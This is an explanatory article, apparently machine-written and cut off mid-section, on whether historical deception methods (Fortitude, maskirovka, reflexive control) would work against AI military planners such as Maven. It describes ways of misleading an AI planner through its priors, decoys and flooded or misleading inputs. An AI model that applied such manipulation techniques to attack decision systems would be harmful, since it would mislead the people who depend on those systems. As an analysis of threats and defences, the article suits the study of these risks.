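# Strategic deception operations against AI military planners

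## What is strategic deception, and what is an AI military planner?

Strategic deception means giving an enemy false or confusing signs of one's forces and intentions so that they make a decision that suits the deceiver. The best-known case is Operation Fortitude. In 1944, the Allies used it to keep German divisions waiting near Calais while the invasion landed in Normandy. Fortitude misled the staff officers who prepared intelligence estimates and plans, and through them the commander they served. Armed forces now give part of that staff work to software, which raises the question of whether a similar operation would work against a machine, and whether it would work better or worse than it did against people.

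Both terms need definitions because people use them broadly. "Deception" can refer to a camouflage net or a fictitious army, and "AI planner" can refer to anything from an image classifier to an AI system that could do a general's job, which nobody has built.

### Changing a decision

The US military defines military deception as deliberately misleading enemy decision makers, thereby causing them "to take specific actions (or inactions)" that help the deceiver's own mission (quoted in *WiP*, a paper on decoys in computer networks by Landsborough, Rowe and colleagues, 2024). The false belief is only a means to that action, as British planners in Cairo learned early in 1941. They led Italian commanders to expect an attack on British Somaliland, hoping that the Italians would send troops there. The Italians believed the story but withdrew instead, which left them with more men further north,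 where the real attack was coming.

Tactical camouflage affects much smaller decisions than strategic deception does. A net over a tank hides it from a pilot deciding whether to drop a bomb, a choice that matters for an afternoon. Strategic deception targets the commander who places armies, and aims to keep enemy divisions in the wrong place for weeks. Camouflage can also be part of a strategic operation, as when a thousand nets together hide a build-up so that the enemy leaves his reserves elsewhere.

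The deception target is the person or system whose decision the deceiver wants to change. The deception story is the false account of forces and intentions that the deceiver wants the target to believe. A channel is any route by which signals reach the target, such as an agent, a radio intercept or a satellite image.

### Six ways of hiding and showing

The standard classification of deception comes from the theorists J. Bowyer Bell and Barton Whaley. They called deception "the distortion of perceived reality" (as reported in Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021, *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning*) and held that there are only two ways to do it: hiding the true (dissimulation) and showing the false (simulation). Each has three variations. Masking, for instance, hides the real by making it invisible, according to both EU vs Disinfo, the European Union's project against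 Russian disinformation, and Pappa and Dirie (2025), who use the scheme to design deceptions against hackers.

Hiding the true:

- **Masking** makes the real thing invisible. A tank regiment sits in a forest with its radios off.
- **Repackaging** disguises it as something else. A canvas cover on a light frame gives a tank the outline of a lorry.
- **Dazzling** leaves the thing in view but makes it hard to pin down. Twenty identical convoys leave a depot at once, and one of them carries the missiles.

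Showing the false:

- **Mimicking** copies the features of something real. A few radio operators reproduce the daily traffic of an armoured division that has moved away.
- **Inventing** fabricates something new. A corps has a number, a badge and a named commander, but no soldiers.
- **Decoying** draws attention elsewhere. Troops make a noisy feint at one river crossing while the bridging units gather at another.

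A large operation uses several of these at once, because inventing an army in the north does little good if the enemy can see the real one in the south.

### Certain and wrong, or merely unsure

Bell and Whaley sorted deceptions by what the deceiver does. The US Army also sorts them by their effect on the target, according to passages from its Field Manual 3-13.4 (February 2019) quoted by the Federation of American Scientists, a research organisation that follows government secrecy. Misleading deception, which the manual calls "ambiguity-decreasing", makes the target confident of one false conclusion, or "especially certain and very wrong". Ideally, the defender's staff is sure which coast will be attacked and in which month, and is wrong about both. Ambiguity-increasing deception leaves the target unsure which of several conclusions is true. For example, an attacker might threaten three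 coasts so that the defender keeps his reserve in the middle, where it is useful to none of them. According to the manual, the expected results are delay, paralysis or a scattering of forces.

They also match each type of deception to a commander's temperament. Confusion tends to work on indecisive commanders who avoid risk, and false certainty on strong-minded ones who accept it. An AI planner can have a comparable setting for how probable a hypothesis must be before it recommends action. Ambiguity stalls a planner that waits for 90 per cent confidence. If the planner always acts on its leading hypothesis instead, the deceiver only has to make the wrong hypothesis look most probable.

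Magruder's principle, the usual guide to choosing a false conclusion, is that strengthening a belief the target already holds is easier than creating a new one. It is named after the Confederate general John B. Magruder, who in 1862 repeatedly marched the same few troops around at Yorktown in front of a Union commander who already thought he was outnumbered. Fortitude also followed this principle. Hitler and almost all his senior advisers expected the landing near Calais before anyone tried to persuade them of it, and the Allies knew this from intercepted messages.

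A machine's counterpart to an existing belief is a prior, the probability it assigns to a hypothesis before new evidence arrives. Programmers may set the prior, or it may result from training data without anyone choosing it.

### Inside an AI planner

An AI planner is a system that uses a model of the enemy to estimate what the enemy will do, then recommends or chooses a plan based on that estimate. A complete planner performs five functions, but most real products perform only some of them. The Maven Smart System, which Palantir builds and which is the US military's main AI platform, illustrates how far each function has been developed. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, gives the fullest public description of the system.

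**Sensing and classification** comes first. Cameras, radars and listening posts collect signals, and software labels what they show, such as a lorry, a launcher or a group of people. In Maven, computer-vision models search satellite images and drone video and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts are still responsible for checking the labels.

**Data fusion** combines reports from many sensors and sources into one picture. The Maven installation at US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, drew on 179 data sources in 2024, and industry sources told CSIS that the number has grown considerably since. Drew Cukor, a retired Marine colonel and Project Maven's founding director, said that before such tools his people spent about 97 per cent of their time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it.

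**The estimate of enemy intent** is the function that matters most to a strategic deceiver. Computer scientists call the task intention recognition, and in the research literature it has a precise form. The software holds a list of goals that the enemy might have. For each goal $g$ it compares the moves seen so far with the best possible moves towards that goal and adds up the shortfall, $\Delta_g$, which is zero for a perfect fit and negative otherwise. In the version that Liu and colleagues use, the probability of a goal, given the observations $o$, then follows from its prior and its fit:

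$$P(g \mid o) \propto P(g)\, e^{\Delta_g}$$

Suppose a column is heading for one of two ports, each equally likely at the outset. Its route so far scores −0.5 for the first port and −2 for the second. The weights are $e^{-0.5} \approx 0.607$ and $e^{-2} \approx 0.135$, so the probability of the first port is about 82 per cent. The calculation assumes that the enemy moves efficiently towards his objective, which is false if the column is marching somewhere for show.

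Public descriptions of Maven don't link it to that formula. Maven helps with intent by using large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text to produce text in reply. Sean Batir, a former Maven chief technology officer at the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, told the journalist Katrina Manson that these models help analysts interpret what an adversary intends to do and can find patterns over time in thousands of detections.

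**Generation of courses of action** turns the estimate into options. NDTV's *US Military Could Use AI Chatbots For War Planning, Palantir Demo Suggests* describes a Palantir demonstration that runs through the functions in order. Radar or satellite data show unusual activity. An analyst asks a chatbot what unit is there, and it replies that the unit could be an armoured battalion, judging by the pattern of equipment. The analyst can send a drone for more pictures and then ask for options, which are an airstrike, long-range artillery, or a ground team.

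**Recommendation** means ranking the options. Maven's software can rank the aircraft and weapons available for a strike, and a user can compare them by time to target, distance and fuel. In the Palantir demonstration, the options go to a commander, who picks one.

The demonstration is tactical. Estimating the enemy can mean working out which battalion is behind a ridge or where the main attack will fall this summer. A sharper photograph can settle the first question but often cannot settle the second. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025) draw nearly the same distinction in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. They separate predictions that rest on physical laws from predictions about people, for which they argue that accurate models and direct data are lacking. No system, they argue, can remove all uncertainty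 about a question such as what the enemy will do.

### What "model-based" means

Any AI planner in this sense is model-based, meaning its output depends on a representation of what the enemy wants, what he can do, and how he would respond to each move. A deceiver can therefore change the plan by changing that representation, whether it is explicit, such as a list of goals with a probability for each, or implicit in millions of numbers that no one can interpret.

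Machine learning researchers use the word "model" more narrowly. They call a method model-based if it reasons with a description of how actions change the world, and model-free if it learns directly how good each action is in each situation, without that description. A program can be model-free in this sense and still depend on a model of the enemy. If it learned what works by playing ten million games against a simulated Russian brigade, its estimates of how good each action is reflect that simulated brigade's habits.

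Three kinds of planner carry their enemy model in different places.

A planner that *searches a game model* works from written rules that define the positions, the moves open to each side, and the value of each outcome. Like a chess program, it looks ahead through each side's possible moves and picks the line that does best against the enemy's best replies. For war, someone has to write the rules first. Military analysts have long built campaign models to predict how a whole operation will go, but few combat models that go beyond physics have been adequately validated, according to research cited by Probasco and colleagues. Scale AI, a contractor on the Pentagon's Thunderforge planning programme, is working on a related method. *Securing America's Decision Advantage* (Tadross and Jonker, 2026), a post on the company's own site, describes software agents that will run thousands of physics-based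 simulations overnight to test proposed courses of action.

A planner that learns by *reinforcement learning* starts without a strategy. It acts in a simulation, receives a numerical reward when things go well, and gradually settles on a policy, which is a rule for what to do in each situation. Its model of the enemy comes from the opponents it faced in training. NATO's science and technology organisation has set up a research team to study this method for decision support, but this is still some way from fielding it.

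A planner built on a *language model* has no written rules or table of the enemy's payoffs. Its information about the enemy comes from its training text and the reports and other documents its users give it. It is also the easiest kind of planner to replace. Maven's tools ran on Claude, a model from the American company Anthropic, until a dispute over terms of use led the Pentagon to exclude the firm. Il Foglio's *Trump over dinner with Amodei* (2026) reports that OpenAI has since taken its place. After such a change, a deceiver who had studied how the old model interprets situations would have to study the new one.

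These kinds can be combined, with a language model drafting options and a simulation testing them. Only the language model is documented as part of the American platform now in daily use.

### What armed forces use in 2026

The number of people using Maven grew from about 50,000 in January 2026 to more than 100,000 by September, a senior Pentagon official said at a conference covered by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. At the same event, the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said the system had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in the first 38 days of Operation Epic Fury, the American campaign against Iran. In October, the Marine Corps extended access from selected units to all its commands, according to Terrill (2026) in *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*, and Marines already file situation reports through a Maven application.

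Most of this is targeting and reporting, not estimating the enemy's plans. But ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley* (2026) reports that Stanley said in September the platform was expanding into force disposition, modelling and simulation. Thunderforge is even closer to staff work. The news digest *Media Monitor* (2026) repeats a claim from the trade outlet Breaking Defense that the programme's planning agents are in use at the US commands for the Pacific and for Europe, and that planning teams in an independent test finished their mission analysis 36 per cent faster with no loss of quality. The claim deserves some caution because it appears alongside publicity for a Scale AI e-book and doesn't name the testers. It also covers only speed and general quality, not how the teams would have performed if someone had been deceiving them.

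NATO's own version of Maven reached what NATO (2026) calls full technical operational capability on 22 June 2026, with permission to run on the alliance's classified network. In the exercise Steadfast Deterrence 2026, it automated the opposing force's responses. *Американският изкуствен интелект, който преобразява НАТО в по-опасна военна машина* (2026), from the Bulgarian news site Actualno, gives a hypothetical example of its use. If Russia moved its 76th Guards Air Assault Division out of Pskov, some 30 kilometres from the Estonian border, the software would flag the move, show where NATO forces stood, and suggest which of them to send in response. The site adds that such suggestions are not binding and that "technical" readiness does not mean that every data feed and trained user is in place. The example still illustrates the kind of decision a deceiver would want to influence.

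Staff habits slow this down. Colonel Arnel David, who runs NATO's Maven task force, complained in Forces News' *Melting the frozen middle* in November 2026 that generals and admirals were keen but officers of his own rank preferred to stick with PowerPoint. France, wary of depending on an American supplier, has tested its own command system, Arcadia, in a NATO exercise, according to AFCEA's *NATO Task Force Maven Is a Good Thing, Says Program Director* (2026).

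The evidence on China and Russia in Probasco and colleagues dates from April 2025 and is indirect. The Chinese army had invited proposals for decision-making software for battalion and company commanders, and a Chinese firm, StarSee, was advertising a "Real-time Combat Intelligence Guidance System". These show what the army wants and what a company hopes to sell, but not that the army uses such software. A battalion is also several levels below the headquarters that a deception like Operation Fortitude would target. According to the study, Russian staffs already rely on algorithms to weigh forces against each other and determine courses of action in a highly formulaic way.

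### Full deference is a projected case

In the Western systems, people still make the decisions. In Maven, analysts validate the labels and a user orders the strike. Australian defence analysts quoted by Probasco and colleagues consider high-level strategy beyond the current state of the art. A commander who carries out an AI planner's campaign plan without making his own estimate of the situation therefore does not yet exist, and claims about how easily an enemy could fool such a commander's machine are projections.

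The projection is not idle, however. Tadross and Jonker look forward to a shift from the human "in the loop", who approves each step, to the human "on the loop", who supervises. They have a product to sell. Rosen and Anderson-Samways, in *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo that warns against careless use of these tools, expect something similar and dislike it. On their account a person formally authorises the use of force, but by then the software has already framed the choice, and the real scope of human oversight is likely to narrow as the systems improve. (Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, is part of their worry.)

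How much a commander defers to an AI planner also determines which of them is the deception target. If the commander makes up his own mind, he is the target and the planner is one more channel to him. A false signal then has to get through the software and persuade a person who may have other sources. If he defers fully, the planner is the target, and the deception story only has to mislead the software. Present systems fall between these cases. Commanders still largely make up their own minds on the kind of decision Fortitude was meant to influence, but they defer to some extent when choosing what to bomb next.

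## How did Fortitude, maskirovka and decoy forces deceive human staffs?

There is no public record of a strategic deception against an AI planner in wartime, so the evidence has to come from human staffs that were deceived. Some of their errors came from ambition, rivalry and hope, which might not affect a machine. Others came from having too little information and letting the enemy supply much of it, and it is less obvious how a machine would avoid those.

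### Fortitude South, step by step

Two US Army officers, Askew and Salinas, point out in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute that nearly two million troops and several thousand ships were gathering in southern England. The Allies couldn't hide an invasion that large, only where it would land. Fortitude South, the part of the operation that concerned France, aimed to keep the German Fifteenth Army near Calais, above all in the weeks after the Normandy landing, when its divisions might have helped to push a small beachhead back into the sea.

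Fortitude's cover story was that the main blow would fall at Calais and that any landing elsewhere would be a diversion to draw off German reserves. A German officer who believed this before 6 June could go on believing it after the Normandy landings, because he could take them for the diversion he expected.

The Allies needed a second army for their feigned second landing. Colonel David Strangeways, who ran deception for General Montgomery's army group, proposed using the First US Army Group and filling it with a mixture of real and fictional formations. According to *Operation Quicksilver (WWII)*, the Allies had formed this headquarters for administrative purposes and never used it, and the Germans had already discovered it through radio intercepts. The choice was clever because the Germans had found the name themselves and had no reason to think that anyone had planted it.

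General George Patton took command of the phantom force. German leaders assumed he would play a major part in the main attack and did not consider that the Allies might use such a famous general as a decoy. Radio operators simulated the traffic of the army group's units and gradually increased it, as real headquarters do before an operation. In south-eastern England, the Allies set up false headquarters, signal stations and restricted zones, with dummy equipment for German reconnaissance aircraft to photograph.

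The double agents told the Germans what all this activity meant. As far as anyone now knows, British security had caught or turned every German spy in the country. The Twenty Committee, named after the Roman numeral XX (a double cross), decided what the double agents reported. Its star agent was Juan Pujol, a Spaniard codenamed Garbo, who claimed to run a network of more than two dozen informants but had invented them all. One of them, an ex-seaman in Swansea, supposedly had contacts of his own, including a soldier in the 9th Armoured Division and the leader of a group of extreme Welsh nationalists, according to Weapons and Warfare. Between 1 January and 6 June 1944, Pujol sent 500 radio messages to Madrid. From there his reports went to the German high command and to Foreign Armies West, the army's intelligence department for Britain and the United States.

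Accounts differ on which channel mattered most. A 1996 US Army intelligence bulletin, available as the Federation of American Scientists' *Fortitude South*, gives signals deception a major role. Roger Hesketh, the British officer who wrote the Allies' internal history of the operation, traced what the Germans believed mainly to the agents. If he was right, much of the radio work reached few Germans. It was still useful, because silence from an army group that Garbo said was in Kent would have been suspicious.

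The Allies could also check whether the deception was working. Through Ultra, the British programme for reading enciphered German messages, they saw which reports German headquarters repeated and believed. They also read the telegrams that the Japanese ambassador in Berlin sent home. These provided unusually direct evidence in late May, about a week before the landings, when the ambassador reported a conversation in which Hitler said he expected diversions in several places, including Norway, Denmark and the French Mediterranean coast, followed by an all-out attack across the Straits of Dover.

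Fortitude continued after the landings on 6 June. Early that morning Garbo tried to warn Madrid that the invasion fleet had sailed. The warning came too late to do harm, and it made him look even better informed. Three days later he sent a long message arguing that Normandy was a diversion, since Patton's army group had not moved. Within about a day the German high command cancelled an order that had begun moving armour from the Calais sector to Normandy. As real units left England for France, the Allies replaced them in the story with invented ones. D-Day Overlord's *British phantom divisions (operation Fortitude)* lists one of these, a 5th Armoured Division with its headquarters at Newmarket. At the end of July the Germans awarded Garbo the Iron Cross.

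### Fifty divisions that looked like eighty

Just before the invasion, Foreign Armies West believed there were about 80 Allied divisions in Britain (accounts vary from 79 to 89). The true number was about 50.

This mistake helped the Allies more than the belief about Calais did on its own, because it made that belief reasonable. By the end of June the Allies had roughly 25 divisions in Normandy. Their real total was 50, which left about 25 more, many of them already on their way to France. But the German estimate of 80 left 55, more than twice as many as had landed. Anyone who trusted that estimate had to explain what the other 55 were for, and a landing at Calais was a plausible answer.

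Deception accounted for only part of the excess, and some of it came from the department's own habits. The 9th Armoured Division, for instance, had been a real home-defence division until the British disbanded it in 1944. D-Day Overlord records that the Germans went on listing it as part of Patton's army group and that the Allies maintained it on paper. Garbo's fictitious seaman supposedly knew a soldier, also fictitious, in the same division.

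Lieutenant Colonel Roger Michel took over the department's English section at the end of 1943, under Colonel Alexis von Roenne. As the story is usually told, officers higher up habitually cut the department's figures by about half because they thought them alarmist, so Michel proposed doubling the figures first to offset the cut. Von Roenne agreed, but then the cutting stopped and the doubled figures went forward. The Warfare History Network writes that the two men's dealings "would change the outcome of World War II", but the story rests largely on post-war recollection and not every historian accepts it, so it is a weak explanation for the whole surplus. The wish to stop Hitler from moving too many troops from France to the eastern front was probably another reason to overestimate.

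Von Roenne may also have had a political motive. Back to Normandy's *Alexis Baron von Roenne* describes him as a monarchist and a committed secret opponent of Nazism, and the regime executed him in October 1944. Some writers have wondered whether he inflated the figures on purpose. But he also believed in a fictitious British Fourth Army in Scotland and expected it to move down to Kent, so honest error explains his record about as well as sabotage does.

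### How much did Fortitude change?

Hitler's delay in reinforcing Normandy suggests that Fortitude had a large effect. WW2 Days' *Operation Fortitude Deception Ready for Live Testing* recounts that he held back reinforcements from the Calais region for nearly seven weeks. German commanders had enough reserves to counter-attack as they had at Anzio in Italy a few months earlier, but they kept them near Calais. Askew and Salinas think that this gave the Allies crucial time.

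Sceptics, including the historians Craig Bickell and Mary Kathryn Barbier, think that popular accounts exaggerate the deception's effect. The Germans had their own good reasons to expect a landing at Calais, because it was the shortest crossing, within easy range of fighters from England, and on the direct road to Germany. By February 1944 German planners also feared several landings at once or in succession, according to Feldgrau, a website on the German forces. They had sent an SS panzer division to the Avignon area as a reserve for the south coast. If many attacks were coming, they couldn't weaken any quiet sector to concentrate on one, and they would struggle to tell which attack was the main one. On this view, the divisions would have stayed scattered without Garbo's help. Allied aircraft had also wrecked bridges and railways, so some units could not have moved quickly even with permission.

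Nobody can rerun June 1944 without Fortitude, and "Hitler kept the divisions there" does not show that Fortitude kept them there. But the sceptics' best evidence explains the German belief about *where* much better than it explains the belief about *how many*. A fear of further landings should fade as the Allies commit their troops in Normandy. It lasted into July because the Germans thought that dozens of divisions were still waiting, and for that the Allied deceivers deserve a large share of the credit. It seems fair to say that Fortitude prolonged a mistake that the Germans had already made. (Rommel, who commanded the army group on that coast, stopped believing in a second landing, if WW2 Days is right. So the story did not convince everyone who had heard it.)

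### Cockade, which nobody believed

The Allies had tried something similar a year earlier, in 1943, and failed. Operation Cockade was meant to pin German divisions in the west and tempt the German air force into a battle over the Channel by faking threats to the Calais coast, Brittany and Norway. It ended on 9 September with a mock invasion, in which ships and landing craft sailed towards Boulogne under heavy air cover and turned back.

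The Germans hardly reacted. That summer they moved divisions out of France to Italy and the eastern front, which was the opposite of what the planners wanted.

Cockade's mock cross-Channel invasion in 1943 was as plausible in its location as the 1944 deception would be, but its timing was wrong. German staffs did not expect an invasion that year and had accepted the risk of a thin defence in the west. Cockade therefore violated Magruder's principle by trying to change a belief instead of reinforcing one. This required strong evidence, which the deceivers lacked the means to produce. The Admiralty refused to offer battleships as bait, and most of the landing craft were in the Mediterranean. On the day of the mock invasion, those craft were putting a real army ashore at Salerno, and the genuine signals from Italy contradicted the false ones. However, some of Cockade's invented units stayed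 in the German files, where Fortitude could use them again.

### Maskirovka before Bagration

Soviet maskirovka covered concealment, imitation, feints and disinformation, and commanders planned it as part of the operation. The word means "disguise" or "camouflage", but *The Future of Deception in War* (Ryan and Singer, 2025) draws on other scholars to explain that the idea is wider and centres on a believable falsehood that conceals the truth.

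Maskirovka had its largest success in June 1944, the month of the Normandy landings, when the Red Army prepared Operation Bagration, an attack on the German Army Group Centre in Belarus. German intelligence reasonably expected the summer offensive further south, in Ukraine, where the Soviets had won their recent victories and kept most of their tank armies. Early in May, the Soviet high command told one of its southern army groups to simulate a build-up of eight or nine infantry divisions with tanks and artillery. The troops set out dummy tanks and guns and protected them with real anti-aircraft fire and fighter patrols, because an undefended concentration would have looked suspicious. Meanwhile, the real units in Belarus moved by night and kept off the radio, and only five people knew the entire plan.

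As a result, German staffs saw a threat in the south that was partly fake and missed whole formations in the centre, including the 5th Guards Tank Army. They predicted a quiet summer for Army Group Centre and expected far fewer tanks there than the roughly four thousand that came. Acting on this forecast, they moved a panzer corps from the centre to Ukraine at the end of May, which took away nearly nine-tenths of the army group's tanks, by the usual count. When the attack came, the Germans lost about 28 divisions.

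Historians argue less about this deception than about Fortitude, partly because the German transfer is documented and came before the battle. As with Calais, though, the Germans were inclined towards the wrong conclusion before the deception began.

### Decoys in Kosovo

During NATO's 78-day air campaign over Kosovo in 1999, Yugoslav soldiers built decoy tanks out of wood and plastic sheeting and decoy guns out of pipes and old wheels. They set them out for pilots who mostly flew above 15,000 feet. Thomas (2004) notes briefly in *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory and the Military* that the decoys fooled NATO's sensors and that NATO fired at them.

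How often this happened is still disputed. At the end of the campaign the Pentagon claimed about 120 tanks, 220 armoured personnel carriers and up to 450 artillery pieces and mortars. A NATO review in September 1999 lowered this to 93 tanks, 153 carriers and 389 guns and mortars. In May 2000 *Newsweek* reported that US Air Force investigators who searched the ground had found only 14 wrecked tanks, 18 carriers and 20 artillery pieces.

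| | Pentagon, June 1999 | NATO review, September 1999 | Ground search, as *Newsweek* reported it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | about 120 | 93 | 14 |
| Armoured carriers | about 220 | 153 | 18 |
| Artillery and mortars | up to 450 | 389 | 20 |

The two figures measure slightly different things. NATO counted successful strikes, using cockpit video and other reports as well as wrecks, and its defenders replied that the Yugoslavs had towed many hulks away before the investigators came. Misses and double counting would also widen the gap between 93 and 14, so it can't be used to work out how many decoys the pilots hit. The dispute shows that NATO could not settle how many tanks it had destroyed, even with complete control of the air and weeks of peace in which to check. The decoys also wasted bombs, but Belgrade withdrew from Kosovo anyway. Decoys have since mattered more in Ukraine, where expensive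 missiles are often scarce.

### What Whaley counted

Four cases prove little about how often deception works. The usual source for a general answer is *Stratagem* (1969), a study of deception and surprise in 168 battles since 1914 by Barton Whaley, Bell's partner in classifying deceptions. Its two best-known findings are that attackers who used deception nearly always achieved surprise, and that defenders who were surprised lost about five men for every one the attacker lost, compared with roughly equal losses when there was no surprise.

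These numbers are less reliable than people usually assume. Whaley took his battles from written histories, which cover successful surprises at length. A failed deception may leave no trace, because the intended victims never noticed it. Cockade, which failed, is known only because the Allies kept their files. The numbers also don't establish that deception itself reduced losses. An army with the time and secrecy to plan a deception often has better intelligence and more freedom to choose when to fight, and either would reduce its losses even without deception.

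Ryan and Singer quote Whaley's view that armies had practised deception too "intermittently and idiosyncratically" for it to gain a firm hold on doctrine. This irregularity also makes it hard to treat his battles as repeated trials of the same thing. Ryan and Singer also cite the RAND researchers Scott Gerwehr and Russell Glenn, who found in 2003 that the study of deception among animals was richer and more rigorous than the study of deception in war. Whaley's figures therefore support the claim that deception can succeed against capable opponents, and often has, but they do not give the odds for the next attempt.

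### Reflexive control

Soviet theorists sought something more exact than a collection of ruses in reflexive control, the theory of feeding an opponent information that leads him to choose, by his own reasoning, what the deceiver wants. In the definition Thomas uses, the specially prepared information inclines him "to voluntarily make the predetermined decision".

Deception works through what the Russian colonel S. Leonenko called the filter, the set of concepts, knowledge, ideas and experience a commander uses to separate useful information from useless and true from false. The deceiver studies the filter to find its weak link, then sends information that will pass through. Garbo's reports passed through the German filter because they came from an agent who had been right before, or seemed to have been, and because they agreed with what Hitler already thought.

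Major General M. D. Ionov sorted the methods under four headings:

- **Pressure**, such as shows of force, ultimatums and raised alert levels.
- **False information about the situation**, which covers most of what Fortitude did: mock installations, invented links between units, weakness on display in a strong place.
- **Influence on the enemy's way of deciding**, for example by repeating the same exercise until he takes it for routine, or by publishing a deliberately distorted doctrine.
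- **Changes to the time he has**, as when a sudden attack forces a hasty decision.

Leonenko also gave each side in the contest a number, its degree of reflex. Side A's degree is zero if it ignores what side B will do. It is one if A models B but assumes that B takes no account of A, two if A allows for B being at degree one, and so on. According to the theory, the side with the higher degree is more likely to win. At Calais, the Germans modelled the Allies as attackers looking for the best route, while the Allies expected the Germans to model them that way.

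Thomas gives an example from Moscow in October 1993, when opponents of President Yeltsin were occupying the parliament building. The police reputedly let demonstrators overrun one of their communication posts. Two officers then staged a conversation on an unused radio frequency about storming the building, with orders to "get the Chechen", meaning the parliament's speaker, Ruslan Khasbulatov. Within minutes, Khasbulatov and another leader came out on the balcony and urged the crowd to seize the television station, which gave Yeltsin his grounds to act against them. The only evidence that the fake conversation caused the speech is the timing.

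That weakness is general. *Russia's Reflexive Control Theory* (Thomas, 2019) collects some twenty uses of the idea in Russian writing and practice, from arms negotiations and nuclear deterrence to infected emails sent to supporters of the opposition politician Alexei Navalny. A theory that covers all of those has become a name for getting people to do things. It is still useful as a description of what a deceiver has to know about his target, and its origin also makes it useful here.

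### A theory from a computer centre

Vladimir Lefebvre developed reflexive control in the early 1960s at the First Computer Centre of the Soviet Ministry of Defence, where his group wrote algorithms for automated decision-making. His colleagues used game theory and insisted on guaranteed results, meaning choices that would hold up whatever the enemy did. In 1963 Lefebvre proposed a different machine with three parts, one to simulate one's own decisions, one to simulate the adversary's, and one to decide. This account comes from Chotikul's *The Soviet Theory of Reflexive Control in Historical and Psychocultural Perspective* (1986), a US Naval Postgraduate School study for a military test unit, the C3CM Joint Test Force. Lefebvre's design is close to the definition of an AI planner. He noticed that a machine able to simulate the enemy's reasoning could also be used to work out which inputs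 would mislead the enemy.

Chotikul also writes that Soviet experiments showed reflexive control can work without feedback, so a deceiver who understands the target well enough needn't monitor how the target receives the story. This would matter a great deal if it held up. The Allies in 1944 had excellent feedback and relied on it. However, Chotikul's estimate of the theory's power is less useful than her account of its origins. She calls her work preliminary and relies heavily on Lefebvre, who had emigrated to the United States and was keen to raise the alarm. He told her that American society had a degree of reflection of zero and Soviet society a degree of one, but these numbers don't measure anything. She also takes seriously the idea of influencing behaviour at a distance by psychic means.

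Later Russian officers asked what would happen when the target had computers. Leonenko, writing in 1995, thought computers could make deception harder or easier. A computer processes data and calculates options quickly and accurately, so it can help the target detect a deception. But it lacks human intuition, which in some cases might make reflexive control easier. He worried especially about reconnaissance equipment and weapons guidance systems, which he called "impassive in assessing what is occurring", meaning that they do not register the things that would make a person uneasy. Thomas built on this by distinguishing a force's satellites, radars and other sensors from the people who interpret what they collect, and asked how manipulating the sensors would affect those people's thinking.

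Leonenko was writing about the computers of 1995 and did not test his opinion. More recent writers have gone further. V. N. Karankevich, a Russian author cited by Thomas, wrote in 2006 that the spread of information technology in command systems favours reflexive control, since one can distort true data in enemy networks or replace it with false data. This is close to hacking, which Tikhanychev's *Battlefield informatization* sets aside. It considers an enemy whose software works as its makers intended but reaches the wrong conclusion because of what it observed.

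Tikhanychev writes that deception has so far been, in effect, one person working against another, and that American deception planning still treats the human decision maker as the only target. Ryan and Singer give a similar account of American doctrine, which they say normally treats the enemy's reconnaissance system as a means of reaching the decision maker. Software now combines the data and gives an operator the result, usually without an explanation. Tikhanychev therefore wants a method for predicting what information the enemy's systems will gather about one's own forces, choosing how to distort it, and forecasting the decision that will follow. He also points out that military developers tend to build on ready-made AI models, which are few and which both sides can study.

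His evidence falls well short of his ambition. He cites patterns that stop image-recognition software from seeing an object, and protesters in the United States who halted driverless cars by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. Both examples involve narrow systems making one simple judgement, whereas a staff estimate combines hundreds of reports over months. He treats deceiving such an estimate as a problem still to be solved. Askew and Salinas, on the American side, are at a similar stage. They advise commanders to deceive the enemy's algorithms as well as his generals, by feeding the algorithms accurate but misleading data, or by flooding them with false and unfamiliar signals until the enemy's staff stops trusting the algorithms. Their supporting examples, Cannae and Normandy, involved no algorithms.

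### Which causes were human?

If these deceptions worked only because people are vain and tired, they say little about machines. So it is worth going through the causes.

Careerism and rivalry are clearly human motives. Garbo's controllers in Madrid owed much of their standing to him, so they had little reason to look for proof that he was a fraud. In February 1944 Hitler dismissed the head of the Abwehr, the military intelligence service, and gave most of it to the rival SS service, which hardly encouraged anyone to admit a mistake. Von Roenne's hatred of the regime, if it affected his figures at all, was another human motive.

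Wishful thinking, also a human trait, probably helped the deception at Army Group Centre, where a forecast of a quiet summer was welcome. It explains Calais less well, because the belief that another 55 divisions were about to land was not comforting. The record does not clearly show that fatigue was decisive in any of these cases, though the Russian theorist S. A. Komov recommended overloading the enemy with conflicting messages, which works partly by wearing people out.

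Other causes would have affected any reasoner in the same position. Calais was the most likely landing place for someone who had only a map and the range of a fighter aircraft. The British controlled every German agent in Britain, so reports that seemed to confirm one another came from a single source. Berlin could infer that a division didn't exist only from hearing nothing from it, and the Allies sent false signals to prevent that silence.

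There is also the question of what it costs to be wrong. Let $p$ be the probability of a second landing at Calais, $C$ the damage if it comes and the reserves have left, and $N$ the damage in Normandy if they stay put for nothing. Holding the reserves at Calais is the better choice whenever

$$p\,C > (1-p)\,N$$

Suppose that an undefended Calais would be three times as bad as a weak counter-attack in Normandy. Then it is right to hold the reserves at Calais as long as $p$, the probability of a main landing there, is above one quarter. The Allies therefore only had to maintain reasonable doubt for a few weeks, and a perfectly rational planner with the same information would have held the reserves too.

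Two of the causes are harder to classify as either specific to humans or shared with machines. Expecting the Allies' most aggressive general to lead the main attack was a sensible inference from Patton's record, and a program with the same record might well draw it, even though the German fixation on him looks like hero worship. Michel's doubling was motivated by office politics, which machines don't have, but the error arose because one stage of a process corrected for a known bias in the next stage and kept doing so after the bias had gone. Engineers can build the same error into software.

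A staff can counter an enemy's control of its information by using a channel the enemy doesn't control, even a simple one. In a story Tikhanychev takes from General Shtemenko's memoirs, the Soviet General Staff had lost track of the German advance in June 1941, so its officers telephoned the directors of collective farms. They worked out where the front was from the answers and from where the phone lines were dead.

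## How do false signals produce a wrong estimate?

An officer in Berlin who treated the reports of the British-controlled agents as independent would become far too confident, and so would a computer that made the same assumption. A short calculation shows how large the error is and what would reduce it.

### Updating the odds

Bayes' theorem is the rule of probability for revising a belief when evidence arrives. It is easiest to follow with odds. The CIA tried the rule out on intelligence problems in 1967, and Zlotnick, in *A Theorem for Prediction*, gives it in its simplest form:

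$$R = P \times L$$

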